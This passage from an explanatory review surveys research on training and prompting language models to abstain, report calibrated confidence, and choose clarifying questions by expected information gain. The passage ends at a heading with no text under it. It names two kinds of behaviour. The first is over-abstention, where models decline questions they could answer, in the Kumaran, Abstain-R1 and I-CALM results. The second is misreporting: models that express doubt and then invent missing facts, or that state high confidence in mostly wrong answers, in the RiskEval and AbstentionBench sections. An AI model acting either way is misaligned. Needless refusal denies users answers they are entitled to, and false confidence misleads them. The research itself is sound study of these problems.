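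In the main experiment, Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics at five values of c at once. The prompt included a different sentence for each value, ranging from an order to always attempt an answer to a request to avoid guessing, so a user can adjust the trained model's caution by changing that sentence. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

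That is a large improvement, but the model still answered too often to maximize its reward. Its success rate was at most 17.8%, so at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. At c = 0.8, its average reward comes to at most 0.76, while abstaining on every problem would have earned 0.80.

The caution partly transferred to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which covers subjects such as medicine and history, the mathematics-trained model's F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A standard instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.590.

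Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game. The fallback was to reach the last turn without hitting a mine or clearing the board. With no reward for the fallback, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With a fallback reward of c = 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led the model to positions easier to win from. Without the reward, it hit mines mostly late in the game, when a risky move was often its only chance of scoring. An agent rewarded only for finishing its task has the same reason to gamble near a deadline. However, they have not tested the method on coding agents or very long tasks.

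### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

An abstention is more useful if it tells the user what the model would need to answer. One example problem in *Abstain-R1* gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A good response abstains and points out that y is undefined.

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,600 worked examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning on a set of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. On unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a small judge model found that its explanation matched a reference. On answerable questions, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The table gives results, in percent, on about 2,900 test questions.

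| Model | Right on answerable questions | Wrongly abstains | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Also explains correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No penalty for wrongly abstaining | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning alone, with more examples | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 |
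| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6 | 8.5 | 52.2 | 46.5 |

Abstain-R1 abstained on more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. But learning to abstain lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by about ten points, compared with the 67.5% reached by training without unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues conclude that it kept its performance on answerable questions because they compare it with the model before training, which did worse. When training did not penalize wrongly abstaining, the model refused more than a third of the questions that had answers.

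The reward trains Abstain-R1 to recognize faulty questions, but not to say "I don't know" when a sound question is too hard for it, which also matters to users. If the model is sure that a question has an answer but can't find it, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so it scores better by guessing.

The trained model's rate of abstaining on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on one test set it hadn't trained on, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on another. The reward has no setting that a user can change after training. Prompting can achieve something similar in a larger model. With five examples in its prompt, Qwen2.5-32B explained what was missing in 60.1% of unanswerable cases and answered 70.8% of the answerable questions correctly.

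### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer who doesn't know the penalty in advance can train the model to report its confidence and choose a threshold later. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RLCR. The model reasons, answers, considers how uncertain it is and states a confidence q. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of q.

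If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

The part in brackets multiplies out to p − 2pq + q², which leaves 2pq − q². This can also be written as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is never below zero, and it is zero only when q = p. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability, which gives p². Since p² rises with p, the best answer to choose is the one most likely to be right. In the backups example, naming January with a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average. Naming January with complete confidence earns 0.40, and naming March with its true probability of 0.3 earns 0.09.

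Both parts of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier penalty, an honest answer of January would lose 0.21 on average, while an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 would lose nothing. Adding 1 for a right answer removes the incentive to give the absurd one. That addition isn't enough with a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 1. An answer with an honest confidence of 0.5 then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

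Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs in two thirds of the cases. They tested it on the same kind of question and on six other datasets, and compared it with a model rewarded only for right answers. They also paired this second model with a separate classifier, itself a full language model, to estimate its confidence.

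| Training | Accuracy, same kind | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so a threshold of 0.8 would be unreliable there unless the scores were rescaled. Damani and colleagues also found that the model's stated confidences in contradictory answers to the same question often added up to more than 1.

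Most of the benefit came from the reward. The trained model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip its discussion of uncertainty, an instruction that cut the length of its responses by more than half. Asking the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR avoids over-abstention in training because the model always has to answer. How often the finished system abstains depends on the threshold, which a developer can change at any time.

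### Rewarding the ranking

When coverage is fixed, a system only needs to rank its answers correctly. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward this ranking directly in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, using a method called RLSR. They pool 1,536 responses to different questions and sort them by stated confidence. Each response gets a weight that increases with its rank, from nearly 0 at the bottom to about 0.7 in the middle and 2.3 at the ninetieth percentile. The weight is added to the reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong, so confident errors get the largest penalty. The total reward reflects the area under the risk-coverage curve.

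Luo and colleagues trained models with RLSR and RLCR on the same questions. On familiar questions, RLSR ranked answers better, with an AURC of 0.44 against 0.51 for RLCR, but it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.24 against 0.05. Among the most confident tenth of answers, 66.0% were right with RLSR and 53.5% with RLCR. RLSR also ranked answers better on six other datasets, with an AURC of 0.41 against 0.46. The model scored 0.44 on those datasets before either kind of training, so RLCR made the ranking slightly worse in this comparison.

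Training with this reward may push answers with a 0.6 and a 0.9 probability of being right towards the same high confidence. An answer with probability p of being right receives an average reward of (2p − 1) times its weight, so a higher rank increases the expected reward for any answer with p above 0.5. The total reward for the pool is highest when the answers are in the right order, but each response receives only its own reward.

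Something like that may have happened on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Luo and colleagues wanted at least 75% of the given answers to be right and chose thresholds on 1,272 validation questions. RLSR needed a threshold of 1.0, the highest possible. On the 1,273 test questions, it answered 38 (3.0%) and got 30 of those right (78.9%). RLCR answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%), missing the target. These samples are too small to show that one method controls errors better than the other. With either method, a doctor would have to handle at least 97% of the questions.

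### A trained policy or a separate selector

Terven and colleagues built a learned selector that leaves the answering model unchanged, and compared it with reinforcement learning on the same model. They trained the model in four ways at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, three times each, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. The best of the four averaged 0.009 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.042 for the selector. None of their changes to the reinforcement learning reliably improved the results, which varied widely from one run to the next.

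When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%, while coverage for the model trained at all three thresholds fell by only 2 percentage points. Coverage changed by about the same amount for a version whose reward ignored the threshold in the prompt, so the model had barely learned to connect the threshold with the penalty for an error.

This doesn't rule out reinforcement learning in general. Terven and colleagues used only 504 questions for reinforcement learning, compared with 2,000 for the selector, and didn't let the model reason before answering. Arora and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps or more, and changing the prompt had a large effect on their model. On mathematics, their model also had more successes and fewer errors than an RLCR model with a threshold on its stated confidence, across the whole range of settings.

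Damani and colleagues found that RLCR ranked answers better than a separate classifier on the two-paragraph questions, but when they trained on mathematics, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR only 0.67. Adding a short round of fine-tuning before RLCR raised the AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

On this evidence, a selector is the safer choice for single questions with a known type of answer, because a developer can retrain or rescale it without changing the model, though it adds a second pass for every answer. It still works poorly on new subjects, as its negative score on NQ-Open showed. A selector that checks only the final answer is of little use in Minesweeper or to an assistant deleting files, because the model may already have made the mistake before the check. In such tasks, caution has to be part of how the model chooses each action.

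## Whether models abstain when their confidence is low

Most people who use an assistant have no separate selector or fitted threshold filtering its answers, so the model itself has to say "I don't know" when its confidence is low. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models do this. One found that confidence drives abstention, while the other found that models keep answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer is a hundred times the reward for a right one.

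### Confidence and abstention in a multiple-choice test

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and gave each one four options. One question was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its options were Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate", a less plausible option.

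The experiment had four phases. In Phase 1 the model had to pick an option, which gave two measures of confidence that the chance to abstain couldn't have influenced: the probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling, and the confidence the model stated when it saw its own answer again. Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Phase 3 altered the model's activations, and Phase 4 gave the model a threshold to use.

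In Phase 2, OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its scaled confidence from Phase 1 predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and found that GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of about 77%, which they call its implicit threshold. Abstention falls gradually as confidence rises, from about 73% of the time at a confidence of 57% to about 27% at 97%. The 77% figure also depends on which other variables the fit includes, since the published coefficients for confidence alone put the threshold near 56%.

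| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstained in Phase 2 | Accuracy of given answers | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |

(The accuracies of given answers follow from the shares of right and wrong answers. For Qwen and Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues state slightly higher figures that don't match those shares.)

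Confidence predicted abstention in all four models analyzed. The researchers excluded a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. Their conclusion therefore applies to models that abstain reasonably often under this prompt.

### Why accuracy rose so little

In Phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions, but the accuracy of its answers rose by only 5.4 points from 63.7%, the accuracy that random abstention would have given. Perfect selection would have raised it to 100%, because the model could answer more questions correctly than it attempted. It got 30.0% of all questions right and 13.4% wrong. If its choices were otherwise the same as in Phase 1, it still answered 47% of the questions it had got right and 37% of those it had got wrong. An option to abstain can thus lead a model to over-abstain, declining questions it can solve.

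Part of the reason is that the confidence signals were weak. The scaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used to fit the scaling, but only 0.746 on the test questions. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.546, so it separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance. Even so, it predicted GPT-4o's abstentions almost as well as the scaled confidence did, and the two together predicted them better than either alone.

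Weak ranking doesn't fully explain the model's accuracy. If its confidence in right answers and in wrong answers followed two bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.746 would allow about 82% accuracy at the same coverage. The soft threshold and the influence of other signals probably account for much of the difference. The prompt may also have contributed by warning that some questions might have no correct option. All of them had one, but the model may sometimes have abstained because it distrusted the options.

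This kind of caution helps less than it seems to. A threshold of 77% is right when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 3.3. At that penalty, GPT-4o's Phase 2 answers would average −0.15 per question, which is better than the −0.58 it would get by answering everything but worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining on everything. At a penalty of 1, its abstentions would lower its average score from 0.27 to 0.17.

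### Changing the confidence from inside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other, so in Phase 3 Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations while it runs. They picked 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly. The model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining on 25 of them and only slightly preferred it on the other 25. The pattern was the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. They then added or subtracted this pattern on 500 other questions.

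Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Between these two extremes, the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, but the accuracy of the answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were nearly as accurate as the rest, which again suggests that Gemma was poor at choosing which questions to abstain on.

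The steering clearly changed how often Gemma abstained, but whether the pattern represents confidence in the answer is less clear. The researchers chose the two sets by comparing the probability of the best option with the probability of abstaining, so the pattern may partly encode a preference for the fifth option. In their statistical analysis, probability shifting from the fifth option to the others accounts for 67% of the effect. But Gemma always picks the most probable option, so any change in how often it abstains requires such a shift. A pattern taken from Phase 1, which had no option to abstain, would have been a cleaner test.

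### Stating the threshold outright

In Phase 4 the models were instructed to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to choose the fifth option, which now meant consulting an all-knowing model. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't apply it literally. According to the fitted curves, when the threshold is 80%, DeepSeek becomes more likely to answer than abstain at a confidence of about 84%, Qwen at 89% and GPT-4o only at 99%. Gemma would abstain more often than not even at 100% confidence. For GPT-4o, each ten-point rise in the threshold increased the accuracy of its answers by only about one point.

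Gemma also needed a different prompt. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. With seven of the 20, Gemma abstained on at most 80% of questions at that threshold, though a model following the instruction would have abstained on all of them. Gemma's results therefore come from a prompt chosen because it worked well, and a developer who writes one sensible prompt may find that Gemma abstains much less often.

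### Raising the penalty

Wang and colleagues, who derived the threshold λ/(1 + λ) for language models, tested whether models adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. In their test, RiskEval, they gave ten models the scoring rule, including the penalty λ but not the threshold, and asked for a best answer and a numerical confidence. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100, so the best threshold ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

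Models abstained about as often when the penalty rose. Their stated confidence didn't change much either, which is appropriate because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. A second version of the prompt, which told models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if an outside program had applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. The table shows results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores and losses are divided by 1 + λ so that they can be compared across penalties. The foreseeable loss is the average loss that a model's decisions would produce if its stated confidence were accurate.

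| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Foreseeable loss | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
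| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often detect their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. That fits GPT-5-nano, which stated a confidence of about 0.5 in its answers and submitted them anyway. More than half of its loss was foreseeable from its stated confidence. Failure to act on uncertainty explains little of Qwen3-Next's loss. About half of that model's decisions went against the threshold rule, but its stated confidence was usually so close to the threshold that these mistakes should have added little to its loss. Its main problem was that it stated 94% confidence in answers that were mostly wrong.

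Imposing the threshold raised every model's score, but all ten still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. At a penalty of 10, the answers that pass the threshold must be right more than 91% of the time for their average score to be positive. The ten models had calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85, so a stated confidence of 0.95 is far from guaranteeing that accuracy. GPT-5-nano's corrected score was almost 0 mainly because its stated confidence was so low that the rule made it abstain nearly every time.

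The same threshold rule worked better on GPQA Diamond, where stated confidence was more accurate. Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of only 0.07 on that benchmark, and imposing the threshold raised its score from −0.063 to 0.007. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was underconfident, and the threshold lowered its score slightly by discarding correct answers. Wang and colleagues never rescaled the stated confidences before applying the threshold, so their test probably understates how much an outside rule can help. But even a well-calibrated model might score little more than 0 on the hardest questions at these penalties, because it would have to abstain on most of those questions.

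### Why the two studies differ

The two results are compatible because Kumaran and colleagues studied which questions a model declines under a given prompt, while Wang and colleagues studied whether it declines more of them when the penalty rises. A model would produce both results if its threshold depended on the tone of the prompt and not on the stakes.

One possible reason the stated threshold had an effect and the penalty didn't is that a threshold of 91% can be compared directly with a confidence, whereas a penalty of 10 first has to be converted to a threshold. These models can easily do the arithmetic, but they may not detect that it is needed. This can't be the whole explanation, because models abstained on 27% to 82% of the questions in Phase 2, which gave them neither a threshold nor a penalty.

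The question format may also affect whether models abstain. In the multiple-choice test, abstaining was one of five numbered options, and the model had to respond with a single number. With an open question, the model may already have worked out an answer before deciding whether to give it. However, GPQA Diamond is also multiple choice, and models failed to adapt to the penalty there too.

The remaining possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. The Phase 2 prompt urged caution, and DeepSeek-V3 abstained on 82% of questions. The basic RiskEval prompt asked for the model's best answer, and DeepSeek-V3's successor, V3.2, almost never abstained. But the second RiskEval prompt also urged caution and had little effect. The studies also used different questions and mostly different models, and neither varied these factors one at a time.

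### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the rewards while keeping the model and questions fixed. They gave GPT-5 mini factual questions from PopQA and told it the reward for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. After each abstention, they asked for its best guess, which showed the answer it had withheld.

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, answering is worthwhile when the model's confidence c is at least 0.7, because the expected reward for answering, c − (1 − c), is then at least 0.4. The table shows how the model responded when one of the three rewards became a hundred times larger.

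| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Raising the penalty to 100 had almost no effect, which agrees with RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect. But when abstaining earned 40 and a right answer earned 1, the model should have abstained every time, and it still answered two thirds of the questions it would otherwise have got right. It seems to treat a reward for abstaining as encouragement to be careful, without calculating what each choice is worth.

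The full I-CALM prompt combines the rewards with a request for a stated confidence and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Adding the principles lowered the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 68% to 56%, and the error rate among those answers from 42% to 36%. The request for a stated confidence raised the share answered, which was only 25% without it.

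A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had much less predictable effects. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. A developer who changes models but keeps the prompt could therefore end up with an assistant that answers almost nothing.

Zong and colleagues report that their prompt scored 28.7% higher than an outside threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage. The score is the share of wrong answers withheld plus the share of right answers kept, minus 1. The 28.7% is the average of a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini and rises of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama. For GPT-5 mini, the error rate was 35.5% with the prompt and 32.3% with the threshold. The prompt is useful when a developer can't add an outside threshold, but it isn't a reliable replacement for one.

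### Questions that nobody could answer

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, draws on 20 datasets for more than 35,000 questions that, unlike those discussed so far, have no right answer. One is how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. The researchers created others by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

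Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. The 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had almost the same average performance. Reasoning training made models worse at abstaining. When Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, the reasoning versions abstained on 24% fewer of the questions on average. The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, which reasoning training concentrates on. Letting the models reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

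Some of these models expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, often after inventing the missing information. This resembles GPT-5-nano's behaviour in RiskEval. In one series with a model released after each training stage, the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, as we would expect from the argument about grading incentives. But reasoning training can't be the only cause of low abstention, because the ordinary models in RiskEval didn't respond to the penalty either. The models in AbstentionBench date from around 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed.

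Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to find out why they answer such questions. They took the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely first word of an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the model answered if the difference was positive and abstained if it was negative.

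This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had relevant information. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. They also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones, so reluctance to abstain doesn't fully explain their errors.

Each layer of a language model adds to a running total that determines the next word, so researchers can measure how much each component pushes the model towards answering or abstaining. To find the important components, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question while also pushing all of them open or closed. They counted a component as important if its gate resisted this push. About 5% of components in the median model met this test.

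The components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. On many unanswerable questions, the abstaining components were too weak to reverse the effect of the answering ones. Multiplying the output of the answering components by 10 almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but multiplying the output of the abstaining components by as much as 1,000 left many wrongful answers.

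A small classifier that read these components separately made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the model's own leaning. It also reduced wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Some of that gain comes from training on labelled questions, since another trained classifier that used the model's full activations did nearly as well. The result supports the idea that models fail to use information they have, but it covers only unanswerable questions. A model that has learned a false fact may have no internal sign of the error.

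### Recent models

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that covers newer models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Every model gets the same instruction, so the results show how cautious models are under that wording, but not whether they would adjust to higher stakes.

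The benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then multiplies the average by 100. This is a penalty of λ = 1, so a model should answer when its confidence is above 0.5. A model that takes "confident" to mean 80% sure will lose points by abstaining too often. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, which is the score for abstaining on every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

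The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which includes partly correct answers and abstentions. Two models can therefore have very different rates even when their answers are about equally likely to be wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 a rate of 81%. Haiku got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. Among answers that were either right or wrong, about 58% of Haiku's and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong.

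Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it was not among the top three scores, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

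The published figures also show that the leading models behave very differently. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and score of 46 imply that it got 22% of the questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 would score higher, 68 to 59. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.9, the same answers would score about 18 for Carbon and −130 for Fable 5.1.

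## Choosing a question by expected information gain

Abstaining prevents an error but leaves the user without an answer. A model that asks instead has to choose a question. One way, based on Lindley's 1956 measure, is to pick the question expected to leave the least uncertainty.

### Lindley's measure

Expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy of a belief before a question, minus the average entropy after it. Each possible answer counts in proportion to its probability. With H for entropy,

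EIG = H(unknown) − average H(unknown, given the answer).

Suppose someone is thinking of one of eight objects, all equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A question that splits the objects four against four leaves four candidates, or 2 bits of entropy, whatever the answer, so the gain is 1 bit. "Is it the teapot?" splits them one against seven. A yes has a probability of 1/8 and leaves 0 bits, while a no has a probability of 7/8 and leaves log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 2.46 bits, so the gain is 0.54 bits. Three even splits always identify the object, while naming the objects one at a time takes 4.4 questions on average.

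The same number can be reached from the other side. The entropy of the object and the answer together is the entropy of the answer plus the average entropy that remains in the object once the answer is known. Substituting this into the formula gives EIG = H(object) + H(answer) − H(both). The object and the answer now play the same role, so they can change places:

EIG = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the unknown).

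Statisticians call this quantity the mutual information between the answer and the unknown. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) derives it step by step from Lindley's difference. In the guessing game, the object determines the answer, so the second term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer. The second form suits language models because a yes-or-no answer has only two values, while the unknown might be any animal or any computer program. It also shows that a good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but easy to predict for someone who knows the truth.

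People sometimes answer wrongly. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give the formula for yes-or-no answers that are wrong with a known probability ε. If the true answer is yes with probability p, then

EIG = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε),

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that is yes with probability p. With ε = 0.1, the even split falls from 1 bit to 0.53 and the teapot question from 0.54 to 0.25. After a yes to the even split, the four objects that fit rise from 0.125 to 0.225 each, and the other four keep 0.025 each in case the answer was a mistake.

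Questions with more possible answers can gain more information. Asking which of four pairs contains the object gains 2 bits, and listing all eight objects and asking which it is gains 3. EIG doesn't account for the user's effort, however. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, point out that a question listing every option is tiresome for the user, who has to examine each one.

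### The steps with a language model

A language model doesn't come with a list of eight objects and their probabilities, so a system has to build one. The system has the model propose hypotheses and questions, predicts the answer to each question under each hypothesis, scores the questions, asks the highest-scoring one and uses the answer to update the probabilities of the hypotheses.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which the model has to identify a famous person. Two answers have already established that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. The model lists people who fit, such as Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley, and the system gives each the same probability. The model then proposes questions. For each person and question, the system reads the probability the model gives to each answer. It averages these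 probabilities over the people to get the overall chance of a yes, and uses that to calculate the first term of the formula. The second term is the average of the entropies for each person. The values below are invented.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the person is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
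| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The system asks whether the person is European, drops the people who don't fit the answer, lists some new ones and starts again.

The model's list of people replaces the prior, and its yes-or-no predictions replace the likelihood, which is the chance of each answer if a hypothesis is true. With real probabilities, you could start from the person and predict the answer, or start from the answer and infer the person, and get the same result, but with a language model the results differ. BED-LLM starts from the person because the entropy of a yes-or-no answer is much easier to estimate than the entropy over everyone the model could name. When Choudhury and colleagues reversed the order, GPT-4o's success at guessing animals fell from 93% to 70%.

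Two systems from 2024 had already combined language models with information gain. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, OPEN. The language model identifies the features that matter to a user's preferences, a conventional Bayesian method picks the query, and the language model puts the query into everyday words. In user studies, OPEN did better than earlier methods based on language models or on Bayesian design.

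In *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the model itself proposes questions and sorts the remaining possibilities into those that would get a yes and those that would get a no. The system favours questions that split the possibilities evenly, and simulates a few further questions before choosing one. Across five models and five datasets, this raised success rates by an average of 38.1% relative to simply prompting the model to ask questions. With GPT-4 and a full list of possibilities, it identified 71.2% of common objects within 20 questions, compared with 50.5% for plain prompting, and 67.3% of technical faults, compared with 43.7%. GPT-4 also answered the questions, in place of a person.

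### Missing hypotheses

If the right answer isn't on the list of candidates, the system scores its questions by how well they separate wrong answers. The medical test in *Uncertainty of Thoughts* shows how much this can reduce accuracy. On a dataset with only five possible diseases, GPT-4 with the question-selection method diagnosed 97.0% of cases when it was given the list and 49.1% when it had to draw up its own. Plain prompting fell from 91.3% to 44.2%. Providing the list therefore added about 47 percentage points, while the question-selection method added only about 5.

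Choudhury and colleagues found that models tend to put nearly all their probability on a few hypotheses, even with careful prompting. One remedy is to ask for a batch of hypotheses at once and request variety. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this by scoring 330 varied questions against lists of animals, reasoning that a broader list makes more of the questions informative. Requesting a diverse and representative set raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals on the list, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 with thirty.

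The other remedy is to ignore the model's own probabilities and treat all candidates as equally likely. Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this by having models guess 15 animals, using 20 sampled candidates to choose among five possible questions at each turn. Equal weights worked clearly better than weights based on the model's token probabilities. BED-LLM also uses equal weights. This discards useful information when the model has it, as with the 0.7 on the January backup, but the token probabilities here were apparently misleading enough that ignoring them helped.

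### Beliefs that ignore earlier answers

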